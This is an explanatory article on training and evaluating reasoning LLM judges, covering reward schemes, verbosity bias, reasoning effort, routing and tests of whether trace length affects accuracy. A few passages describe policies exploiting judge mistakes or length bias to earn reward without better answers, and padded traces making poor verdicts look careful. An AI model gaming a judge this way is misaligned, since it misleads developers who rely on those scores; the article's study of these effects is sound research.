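# Rewarding longer reasoning in judge models, and the verbosity it produces

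## How judge models are trained to reason, and which lengths matter

A judge is a language model that evaluates another model's output, either by scoring it or by picking the better of two answers. Developers use judges because human readers are slow and expensive, and because much of what a chatbot writes has no answer key. Many recent judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and those that earn higher rewards become more likely.

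Some training set-ups encourage longer reasoning. A developer can reward length directly, as Chen, Hu and colleagues did in *JudgeLRM* (2025), or other details of training can encourage it unintentionally. Longer reasoning costs more to generate and tends to look more careful. The question is whether rewarding it also improves the verdicts.

### What judges are for

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes three jobs for judges. The first is ranking models on benchmarks by comparing their answers. The second is choosing which answer to use when a model has produced several for one question. In an example from *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), 32 candidate answers per question enter a knockout tournament, which takes 31 comparisons to produce a winner. The third is scoring responses from a model during its training, so that reinforcement learning can make the high-scoring ones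 more likely. A judge's mistakes probably do the most damage in this third job, because the model being trained (the policy) has thousands of chances to learn responses that exploit them.

*RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes ordinary chat models prompted to act as judges, scalar reward models that output only a number, and generative reward models that write a judgment before giving a preference. Scalar models have no written reasoning to lengthen, so the question of reasoning length applies only to the other two.

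Scoring eight responses one at a time, called pointwise judging, takes eight judgments. Comparing every pair, called pairwise judging, takes 28, or 56 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Because pairwise judging takes so many more judgments, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with pointwise scores from 0 to 9 in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Pairwise judging is still the dominant design among generative judges, according to *CE-RM* (2026).

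The order in which the two responses appear matters a good deal in pairwise judging. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge that chose correctly on 63.1% of hard pairs in one order and 51.4% in the other, but on only 42.0% in both orders. A pointwise judge trained on the same data ranked 57.7% of the pairs correctly. It scores each response separately, so order cannot affect it, but it gave both responses the same score on 8.0% of pairs. At 70 billion parameters, the two designs tied at 60.0%.

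### One judgment from start to finish

In one of Chen and colleagues' test cases, a user asks for study notes on the history of the USA. The prompt tells the judge, JudgeLRM-7B, to reason step by step and then score two responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. It also warns against bias from order, length or style.

Response 1 is a paragraph that calls the country's history "tumultuous and tumultuous" and repeats whole sentences. Response 2 is a numbered list of fourteen dated events, from the founding in 1776 to the 21st Amendment.

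The judge then writes its reasoning trace, the text before the verdict, which is about 350 words long here. The trace describes response 1 as vague and repetitive and the list in response 2 as accurate. It also notes that response 1 gives the wrong founding year, 1775. About the last hundred words mostly repeat that response 2 is more specific. The verdict gives response 1 a 2 and response 2 a 9. It counts as correct because three human annotators also all preferred response 2.

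A supervised version of the same base model, trained to imitate labelled examples, did worse on this pair. It wrote its scores first, 5 and 5, and then added a short explanation. An explanation written after the verdict cannot have influenced it and is only a rationale for the reader, whereas a trace written before the verdict could change it.

In training, a program compares the verdict with the label and computes a reward. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the usual form:

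$$R = \mathbf{1}[c = c^*]$$

The reward is 1 if the judge's verdict c matches the label c*, and 0 otherwise. Whitehouse and colleagues use this scheme, while *Reward Reasoning Model* uses +1 and −1.

Chen and colleagues grade judgments more finely. Suppose the history question had been a training item with reference scores of 3 and 9. The judge would earn 3.8 points: 1.0 for correct formatting, 2.0 for ranking the responses correctly, 0.6 for scoring within two points of the reference scores in total, and 0.2 for separating the responses at least as widely as the reference does. A well-formatted judgment that picked the wrong winner would earn 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5.

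Neither scheme checks the argument in the trace. The judge would have received the same 3.8 if it had stopped after catching the wrong date, or if it had reached 2 and 9 through bad arguments.

"Correct" also means matching a label, and the labels used in training often don't come from people. Chen and colleagues trained on scores from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and used human labels only for testing. Liu and colleagues took their training labels from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model. Whitehouse and colleagues built pairs of responses so that they already knew which was better. For chat prompts, the worse response answers a deliberately distorted version of the question, and for mathematics it reaches a wrong final answer.

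### How the reward changes the judge

Most of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. It is attractive for training judges because nobody has to write example reasoning for them to copy. According to *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), GRPO needs only a signal from the final judgment.

For each training item the model writes a group of outputs. Each output receives a reward, and GRPO turns the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better that output did than the rest of its group:

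$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the judge evaluates the history question four times and correctly picks response 2 three times. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.43, or about +0.58, and the incorrect one gets about −1.73. In the version that rewards only outcomes, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output gets the same advantage, so the hundred words of restatement get the same +0.58 as the sentence identifying the wrong date.

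If all four judgments are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the judge learns nothing from that item. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) makes this point for the general case. Easy pairs therefore don't change the judge as long as only the verdict earns reward.

The same arithmetic applies when a trained judge scores a group of responses from a policy. Identical scores leave the policy nothing to learn from, which is why *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) counts how often a judge gives every response in a group the same score. Liu and colleagues average the scores from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so two responses rarely get exactly the same score.

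Some judges are trained on several rewards at once. *JudgePanel* (2026) uses a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them with fixed weights. Because of this normalisation, shrinking the raw size of a bonus does not reduce its influence, but lowering its weight does.

Reinforcement learning is a popular way to train judges, but how much reasoning skill it adds is not entirely clear. Liu and colleagues first trained their judges to imitate the stronger model's traces, then applied GRPO, which helped mainly with formatting. The share of malformed outputs, such as those where the judge never stopped or repeated itself, fell from 5–10% before GRPO to less than 1% afterwards. Part of a gain from reinforcement learning can therefore come from fewer malformed outputs rather than better reasoning.

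### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

Papers on judges use "length" for different texts. Chen and colleagues, for instance, plot the "response length" of their models over training, by which they mean the length of the judge's own output. Elsewhere, "response" means the answer being judged.

Whitehouse and colleagues found that the judge's reasoning traces settled at around 500 tokens for most of their pairwise judges and at 300 to 400 for the pointwise one, which doesn't have to write a comparison. The prompt already has some influence on trace length. Chen and colleagues prompt for a detailed, step-by-step process, while *RM-OPD* (2026) prompts for concise reasoning on the criteria that matter most for the question.

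A judge can pad its reasoning trace or run out of room before it reaches a verdict, and every token uses compute. Liu and colleagues set aside four eight-GPU machines to train the policy and another four just to run the judge. In that kind of training, the policy never sees the trace. Only the scores enter the update, as in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), so extra reasoning that leaves the score unchanged is wasted. If a person reads the trace, padding can also make a poor verdict look well considered.

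The length of the response being judged matters because judges may favor longer responses more than their quality warrants, a tendency known as verbosity bias. A policy trained against a judge with this bias can learn to write more without answering better. A judge may or may not have the bias, whatever the length of its own reasoning trace.

A policy may also reason before it answers. Developers usually hide that reasoning from the judge, which could otherwise end up rewarding the amount of visible working instead of the answer. The training data for *Reward Reasoning Model* contains responses with the intermediate thinking removed. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), an output that breaks the format earns zero reward and stays out of the judge's training data, so that no reasoning leaks into what the judge reads. Even when hidden from the judge, a long reasoning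 trace uses compute, and the policy may overthink, reasoning past the point where it helps. Results about overthinking in policies that solve mathematics problems cannot be assumed to hold for judges without a separate test.

The three lengths can vary independently. Liu and colleagues' policies wrote no reasoning trace and had at most 2,048 tokens for a response, while the judge had up to 4,096 tokens to grade it.

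### Measuring whether verdicts are right

Suppose a judge compares ten pairs that people have already labelled.

| | Judge picks response 1 | Judge picks response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer response 1 | 5 | 1 |
| People prefer response 2 | 2 | 2 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label, here 7 out of 10. Agreement is often another name for the same number, and a more suitable one when the labels are themselves opinions. For example, *PandaLM*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), reports an "accuracy" of 0.6647 for GPT-4, which Chen and colleagues report as an "agreement" of 66.47.

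Precision and recall are calculated separately for each verdict. The judge picked response 1 seven times and was right five times, a precision of 71%. People preferred response 1 six times and the judge agreed in five of those cases, a recall of 83%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 77%. For response 2, precision is 67%, recall 50% and F1 57%. The gap in recall shows that the judge leans towards response 1, which can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 70%.

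Researchers get one F1 for the whole judge by averaging the F1 scores for each possible verdict. A plain average gives 67% here, while an average weighted by how often each label occurs gives 69%. Recall always equals accuracy under the weighted average. Wang and colleagues mix methods in one table, since their largest judge has 0.6687 for both accuracy and recall, while GPT-4 has an accuracy of 0.6647 and a recall of 0.6815. This makes it risky to compare the two F1 scores.

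Ties also strongly affect a plain average of F1 across verdicts, because a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. On the PandaLM test set, removing ties raises JudgeLRM-7B's F1 from 75.05 to 83.47, while its agreement rises less, from 78.28 to 83.56.

Three benchmarks recur in this research:

- PandaLM's test set has 999 human-labelled pairs, 105 of them ties. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs on which their three annotators diverged strongly, often because judging them took extra knowledge. Those may be the very pairs on which longer reasoning would help.
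- RewardBench, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), has about 3,000 prompts in chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response, so guessing scores 50%. Its successor, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *RewardBench 2*, mostly asks for the one right response among four. Models score about 20 points lower on it.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each with one objectively right and one subtly wrong response by the same model. Tan and colleagues run every pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as errors, so a judge that flips a coin each time scores 25%.

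The 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge from Whitehouse and colleagues scores 93.3% on RewardBench and 60.0% on JudgeBench, so JudgeBench leaves more room for improvement.

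## Deciding how much reasoning a judge needs

Anyone setting up a judge has to decide whether it should reason before its verdict and, if so, for how long. Evidence that a judge should reason doesn't settle how long it should do so, because it could gain ten points of accuracy from its first few hundred tokens of reasoning and nothing from the next eight thousand.

### Turning reasoning on

Some models have a switch for their reasoning, so researchers can compare the same judge with and without it. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which judged every RewardBench pair in both orders. They also tried giving the judge other kinds of help while its reasoning was off. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the largest of the three models, which has 4 billion parameters:

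| Set-up | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0× |
| Off, several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3.0× |
| Off, with a written rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3× |
| Off, with a reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4× |
| Reasoning on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8× |

Reasoning raised the average across the four categories from 79.1% to 89.7%, mostly through the Chat Hard and Reasoning pairs. On ordinary chat, the judge was already right 95% of the time without reasoning, so reasoning could add little. In every category, reasoning also made the judge get some items wrong that it had gotten right without it. On Chat Hard, the judge got 22.5% of items right only with reasoning and 4.0% only without it. On ordinary chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so the gains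 and losses nearly canceled out.

The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained about 19 points on both Chat and Reasoning. It stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety, which is worse than guessing, so reasoning does not help enough when a model is too weak for the task.

On safety, the rubric beat reasoning by almost eight points. The comparison is not quite fair, because Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark, and in the one for dangerous requests they specified that refusing is the correct behavior. A rubric for real traffic couldn't specify this, since nobody would know in advance which requests call for a refusal.

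Training a judge to reason can bring larger gains, though their cause is harder to identify. Whitehouse and colleagues trained ordinary Llama chat models with reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 69.5% to 85.7% on RewardBench and from 32.3% to 42.0% on JudgeBench. The 70-billion-parameter model rose from 85.4% to 93.3% on RewardBench and from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench.

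These judges got new training and started reasoning at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The safety scores suggest that training accounts for much of the improvement. The larger judge gained 14 points on RewardBench's safety pairs, while switching on reasoning gained the Qwen3 judge only 3.5. Whitehouse and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to keep, so their results on that benchmark are probably slightly inflated.

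The results on the PPE benchmark are more informative, because the benchmark separates pairs with an objectively correct answer from pairs that record which response people preferred. The 70-billion-parameter judge gained 7.2 points on the first kind and 0.4 on the second. The 8-billion-parameter judge's gains were closer together, at 4.5 and 3.9 points.

Training a model to reason at length in general doesn't always make it a better judge. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested Llama models trained to imitate 800,000 long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The 70-billion-parameter version scored higher than the ordinary chat model on RM-Bench, a test of subtle errors and style bias (80.8% against 69.5%), but slightly lower on JudgeBench (46.0% against 48.6%).

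### Which judgments benefit

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a broader version of the on-off comparison, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Reasoning added 8.3, 4.5 and 5.7 points on average and used about 19, 6 and 6 times as many tokens.

That looks far larger than the 1.8× in the table above because Jayarao and colleagues include the compute for reading the prompt, which reasoning leaves unchanged. Their 4-billion-parameter judge used between 3.6 and 7.3 times as much compute for its output alone, in line with the sixfold increase in tokens. Output is usually the better guide to a bill, since providers tend to charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

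In both studies, the judge writes more than a verdict even with reasoning off. The prompt from Zhang and colleagues asks the non-reasoning judge for a short explanation before its verdict. Jayarao and colleagues' non-reasoning judge used between 16% and 23% of its compute on output, far more than a verdict alone would take. Both studies therefore compare long reasoning with a short explanation, not with a verdict alone.

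Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy on them. Larger models had less to gain from choosing the better mode for each item, because their short judgments were already more accurate. All these models are small by current standards, so a frontier model may gain less than they did.

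From individual cases, Zhang and colleagues draw out three patterns:

- **Reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something.** In one pair, the responses count how many times 7 divides 50 factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The short judgment preferred response B for its more detailed explanation. The reasoning judge worked out the count, 7 + 1 = 8, and saw that B had missed the extra factor in 49.
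- **Reasoning is redundant when the difference is plain.** One response says Mars looks red because of iron oxide and the other says copper oxide. Both judges got it right.
- **Reasoning hurts when it brings in irrelevant considerations.** On a medical question about testing vibration sense with a tuning fork, the short judgment correctly chose response B. The reasoning judge criticized B for not explaining why one fork frequency is better than another, and chose A.

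The third case is weaker evidence than it looks. The short judgment again favored B largely because B was more detailed. Favoring detail led to the wrong verdict on the factorial question, so the correct verdict here may have been luck. The reasoning judge also seems to have reached the wrong medical answer. That error would come from a gap in knowledge, which more reasoning can't fill, rather than from the overthinking that researchers describe in models that solve problems.

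### Sending only some cases to the reasoning judge

If reasoning helps on some pairs and wastes tokens on others, a router can decide for each pair whether the judge should reason. Zhang and colleagues built one called RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing). It converts the question and both responses into embeddings (numerical summaries), and a small neural network uses these to compute the probability of switching reasoning on.

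To train it, they ran the judge in both modes on 40,000 labelled pairs and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. In its basic form, the router solves this problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(z,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(z,a)] \le C$$

Here π is the routing rule, z is a question with its two responses, and a is the chosen mode. The reward r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, c is the number of tokens used relative to a short judgment, and C is the average budget.

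The solution penalizes token use. Suppose a short judgment uses 1 unit of tokens, reasoning uses 6, and the penalty is 0.02 of accuracy per unit. Reasoning is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 5 × 0.02, or 10 percentage points. It is worthwhile for a mathematics pair on which it raises that chance from 60% to 85%, but not for the Mars pair. During training, the penalty rises when the router exceeds its token budget and falls when it uses less than the budget allows.

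The "robust" part prepares the router for questions unlike those it trained on. It gives more weight to items the judge gets wrong, so the router is trained for an unfavorable mix of questions rather than for the best average accuracy. At the setting used for the benchmark tests, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one. A similar weighting of items that need many tokens guards against exceeding the token budget. Zhang and colleagues left this second weighting off for the benchmarks. In a separate test where the new questions needed more tokens than the training ones, it kept token use within budget, but accuracy fell somewhat.

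They also tested the router on a pair of Llama models with 8 billion parameters, one an ordinary chat model and the other trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning:

| | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always the chat model | 67.3% | 1.0 |
| Reasoning on random items | 73.0% | 2.4 |
| RACER, smaller budget | 79.4% | 2.1 |
| RACER, larger budget | 80.9% | 2.9 |
| Always the reasoning model | 79.9% | 4.1 |

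A router that decides when the judge should reason was nearly as accurate as reasoning every time with half the computation, and slightly more accurate with about 70% of it. The router can be more accurate only because reasoning sometimes turns a right verdict into a wrong one.

A simpler idea is to ask the judge whether it needs to reason. Zhang and colleagues tried this with all three Qwen3 models and got a yes from each more than 99% of the time. Someone without thousands of labelled pairs would probably do better to route by subject, sending mathematics and code to the reasoning mode.

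### Turning reasoning up

Many current models let the user set how much they reason, called reasoning effort. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared low effort with medium, the default, across ten models. They used three prompts for each model and effort level, for a total of 60 judge designs. Each design judged whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, were correct.

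Judge accuracy was 96.5% at default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort. Leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes that accept a wrong answer, was 69.2% at default effort and 66.9% at low effort, a difference that was not statistically significant. The prompt affected leniency much more, which fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one.

These judges were given the verified correct answer, so they only had to decide whether another answer matched it, which is often easy even when the original question is hard. The result therefore doesn't show that judges in general need little reasoning.

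The labels also came partly from the judges. Where at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct, and they labeled the other 47 items by hand. If that majority was wrong, a judge that reasoned its way to the right answer would have been marked wrong. All 60 designs agreed on 429 of the 600 items, so effort could have made a measurable difference only on the other 171.

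Of those remaining items, 47 needed settling by hand. Accuracy on them was about 64% at either effort level, although changing the effort flipped 13.5% of the verdicts. On the 124 where nearly all designs agreed, accuracy was 96.1% at low effort and 96.8% at default effort, a gap that was statistically significant on only one of the study's two tests. The effect also varied by model. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Terra lost a point of accuracy, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 0.6.

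Reasoning effort is more likely to matter on a harder task. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had judges grade attempted proofs of olympiad problems. The judges saw a reference solution here too, but a valid proof can differ from the reference, and a flawed one can resemble it until a single bad step. Grayzel measured how often the judge's pass-or-fail verdict matched a human expert's.

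| Judge | Reasoning effort | Agreement | Cost per 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default, about 2,400 tokens | 0.840 | $7.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High, about 10,400 tokens | 0.840 | $28.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Minimal | 0.72 | Not reported |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Extra high | 0.84 | About $0.32 |

For Gemini, the higher setting cost $21.54 more per 200 gradings but did not increase the number of correct verdicts. Ten verdicts changed, with as many becoming wrong as becoming correct.

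With only 200 proofs, the test could have missed a small true gain. Based on the ten changed verdicts, a rough upper limit on that gain is about three percentage points, or six more correct verdicts per 200. Even at that limit, each additional correct verdict would have cost about $3.60.

GPT-OSS-120B gained 12 points, or 24 more correct verdicts per 200. The cost at minimal effort is unknown, but if it were zero, each extra correct verdict would have cost $0.32 / 24, or about 1.3 cents. This upper limit is approximate because the $0.32 comes from a different sample of 200 proofs than the accuracy gain.

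Grayzel concludes that the value of reasoning effort depends on the model, but the models' starting points may matter just as much. Gemini already wrote about 2,400 tokens of reasoning at its default setting, while GPT-OSS-120B started at minimal effort, where it was hardly grading at all. It scored 0.72 on a sample where a judge that marked every proof as failing would have scored about 0.685, based on the number of passing proofs in Grayzel's other samples.

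How much reasoning a judge needs also depends on the task. GPT-OSS-120B was also among Vaugrante and Hagendorff's ten models, and it scored 97.9% at low effort and 98.0% at the default. Their two settings were closer together than Grayzel's, which probably explains part of the difference, but the same model can need a lot of reasoning to grade a proof and very little to compare a final answer with a key.

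### Other ways to spend the tokens

A judge can use more tokens without writing one longer trace. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compares several ways of doing so on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to math problems. The solutions average 7.56 steps, and the judge has to find the first wrong step in each, if there is one.

The simplest judge reads the whole solution and reasons once. A second version does this eight times and takes a majority vote. A third checks each step in a separate call, with the earlier steps as context, and reports the first one it marks as wrong. That also takes about eight calls per solution, so its cost is similar to that of voting. With QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the F1 scores were:

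| Method | Approximate calls per solution | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 1 | 74.5 |
| Majority of eight traces | 8 | 76.8 |
| Each step checked separately | 8 | 79.3 |
| Each step checked eight times | 60 | 82.0 |

Checking steps separately forces the judge to examine each one, whereas a judge writing a single trace can skim some of them. Separate checking beat voting for all four reasoning models in the comparison. The returns diminish quickly, as going from 8 calls to 60 in the last row added only 2.7 points.

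Checking each step separately can also lower scores on easy problems. When one of the other models, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, did this on grade-school mathematics, its score fell from 83.9 to 80.3. This is probably because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of good steps would reject about 14% of correct solutions with seven or eight steps.

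The paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of reasoning tokens. But the extra tokens in this experiment came from separate checks and repeated votes, so the result is not evidence for making a single reasoning trace longer.

Voting helps when a judge's mistakes are random, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Whitehouse and colleagues took 32 verdicts from each of their pairwise judges, and overall accuracy on PPE rose by 1.5 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.8 at 70 billion. In the Qwen3 comparison, combining verdicts from the judge with reasoning off tripled the compute and raised accuracy by about one point.

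Pointwise judges can gain much more from repetition, because averaging their scores breaks ties. Averaging 32 scores for each response raised Whitehouse and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge from 57.8% to 70.0% on PPE.

The rule for combining verdicts should also suit the kind of mistake the judge usually makes. GPT-OSS-120B tended to pass proofs that experts had failed. Grayzel ran it three times on each proof, and taking the majority verdict gave about 0.85 agreement with the experts, the same as a single run. Passing a proof only if all three runs passed it raised agreement to 0.888. At $0.32 per run, that is roughly 9 cents per extra correct verdict, far below even the optimistic estimate for Gemini's high setting.

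What the trace covers may matter more than its length. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes breadth, where the judge considers more criteria, from depth, where it examines the substance of its judgment more thoroughly. For the study notes on American history, a judge reasoning broadly would consider accuracy, coverage, organization and whether the notes suit a student, while one reasoning deeply would check each date.

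They found that breadth helps on subjective preferences and depth on objective correctness, and that using the wrong kind for the task lowers performance. With reinforcement learning, their judge matched its reasoning to the task more closely, using more breadth for preferences and more depth for correctness without being told which kind of task it had. This could help explain why longer reasoning has such mixed effects, since two traces of 1,000 tokens can contain quite different kinds of reasoning.

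### Choosing by task

More reasoning is worth paying for when the accuracy it adds, multiplied by the cost of a wrong verdict, exceeds its cost per judgment. In the proof-grading example, extra-high effort on GPT-OSS-120B is worth paying for if a wrong grade costs more than about 1.3 cents. High effort on Gemini is worth paying for only if a wrong grade costs at least $3.60, even on the most favorable reading of the data.

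Before measuring anything, these are reasonable places to start:

| What the judge has to do | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Match a final answer to a supplied key | Low effort |
| Check mathematics or code | Reasoning on at a moderate setting, then separate checks of each step if accuracy is still too low |
| Grade a proof against a reference solution | Moderate effort, then repeated runs of a cheap judge before high effort on an expensive one |
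| Apply a safety policy | A short explanation and a specific rubric |
| Judge facts the model may not know | A reference answer |
| Predict which response people will prefer | A short trace that covers several criteria |

The advice on preferences is the least certain, because it rests mainly on one trained judge's small gain on PPE and on the findings about breadth.

The next step is to run the judge on labelled examples of the actual task at two neighboring settings and count the verdicts that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If about 5% of verdicts change, as with Gemini, 200 examples give the difference in accuracy to within about three points either way, and getting to within one point takes about 1,900. A developer choosing an effort level for traces that will train a smaller judge can run the same test. If the higher setting shows no clear gain, the lower setting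 is the sensible default.

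## Testing whether length itself changes accuracy

A developer with logs from a running judge might skip that experiment and compare the traces behind its right and wrong verdicts. The traces behind wrong verdicts will probably be longer, since researchers keep finding this pattern in models that solve problems. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) tested a small reasoning model, DeepScaleR, on competition mathematics. Its outputs averaged 2,460 tokens when the answer was right and 6,106 when it was wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across six mathematics benchmarks, even among outputs that finished within the token limit.

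Hard items produce both long traces and wrong answers, so the two would be correlated even if the extra reasoning caused none of the mistakes.

### How difficulty creates the pattern

Suppose a judge evaluates 100 easy items and 100 hard ones, and within each group accuracy is the same whether a trace is short or long. These numbers are invented:

| | Average trace | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
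|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy items | 300 tokens | 90 | 10 |
| 100 hard items | 900 tokens | 60 | 40 |

The traces for the 150 right verdicts average (90 × 300 + 60 × 900) / 150 = 540 tokens, and those for the 50 wrong ones average (10 × 300 + 40 × 900) / 50 = 780. If every trace has its group's average length, the correlation between length and being right is −0.35, even though length has no effect on any item.

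A correlation across items can't show whether length helps or hurts, because the same table could come from a judge that benefits from long traces. Suppose the judge would get only 45 of the hard items right with 300 tokens each. A developer who saw the negative correlation and capped traces at 300 tokens would lose 15 correct verdicts.

### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What it rules out | What can still mislead |
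|---|---|---|
| Compare length and accuracy across items | Very little | Hard items get longer traces |
| Sample the same item several times | Differences in difficulty | A trace may be long because it went wrong |
| Force a reasoning budget | The model choosing its own length | The forcing may disturb the reasoning, and longer traces have different content |
| Rewrite the same reasoning at different lengths | Differences in content | The model reads text it would not have written |

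Su and colleagues also ran the second test, sampling two small models ten times per question and ranking the ten outputs by length. Accuracy was highest for the shortest, second-shortest or fourth-shortest output, depending on the model and benchmark, and lower for the longest ones. Question difficulty can't explain this, because every question contributes one output to each rank.

The decline at the long end is still hard to interpret. If a model makes a mistake, notices a contradiction and spends 1,000 tokens looking for the cause, the mistake has made the trace longer. Su and colleagues also capped outputs at 8,000 tokens. Wrong answers on the competition problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many of them probably counted as wrong only because they hit the cap.

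This test is more informative on some questions than on others. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares each trace's length with the typical length of correct traces for the same question. Length made little difference on questions the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. On questions it sometimes solved, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the typical length and fell as traces got shorter or longer than that.

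A regression can also compare traces within items by giving each item its own baseline. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses one to look for other differences between right and wrong traces after controlling for item and length. On one of two tasks, wrong traces had about 0.4 more hedging phrases per 1,000 characters. On the other, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Such a regression can find signs that a model is having difficulty, but it can't show that removing the hedges would correct the answer.

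Forcing a length budget on a model is a real experiment because the researcher chooses the length. But it can cut the model off mid-calculation or make it continue after it has finished, both of which are rare in normal use. Rewriting controls for more, because it keeps the reasoning the same and changes only the wording.

### Longer traces with the same plan

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, held the reasoning roughly fixed without rewriting any traces. They sampled 25 models many times on the same mathematics questions. They then picked pairs of traces from each model that followed the same plan, with one trace at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Another language model read the traces with their numbers masked and decided whether the plans matched.

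For Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, the raw samples showed a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy. Once the plan was the same, the longer and shorter traces were about equally accurate. The results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were:

| Models | Accuracy of longer minus shorter trace | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 points | +1.0 to +2.7 |
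| 13 other reasoning models | −0.5 points | −1.0 to 0.0 |
| Five non-reasoning models | +0.4 points | −1.6 to +2.3 |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, length helped a few models more. The longer traces raised accuracy by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B, a non-reasoning model, and by 4.6 points for one of the DeepSeek distillations.

Wang and Reid repeated the plan matching with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The pattern held for the two groups of reasoning models, at +3.2 and −0.7 points. The result for the non-reasoning models changed from +0.4 to −2.4, so it depends on which model does the matching.

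They also had a model label what the longer traces added, without telling it which trace in a pair was right. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer trace was right than when it was wrong, but checking was. This suggests that the hundred words of restatement at the end of JudgeLRM's trace on the history notes were unlikely to improve its verdict.

The rewriting experiment in the same paper is less tidy. One of its math problems concerns a boy who has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles the rest. The concise reasoning is three lines of arithmetic, and the verbose version describes each operation in a sentence. The model then reads one version with the numbers masked and gives the answer.

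The verbose version did better in 25 of the 32 combinations of four models and eight benchmarks, by at least one of two methods for checking that the reasoning matched. The gain was typically 1 to 4 points when a language model did the checking. Some differences were much larger and went in opposite directions. On a coin-flip tracking task, the verbose version lowered Qwen3-30B's score by 20.6 points and raised Qwen3-32B's by 16.4.

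The checking methods were sensitive to length. In one set of GSM8K rewrites, the algorithmic check accepted 28.8% of the concise versions and 12.9% of the verbose ones, while the language model tended to accept verbose versions more often. The two methods therefore passed different sets of rewrites, which makes small gains hard to trust.

Padding traces with filler gives a clearer test of length. Wang and Reid padded concise traces from about 19 words to about 119 with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, the padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Traces of a similar length that spelled out the reasoning were 2 to 25 points more accurate than the padded ones on every model. Wang and Reid also compressed traces of 300 words to about 27 without a detectable loss in accuracy, although that test had only 300 samples.

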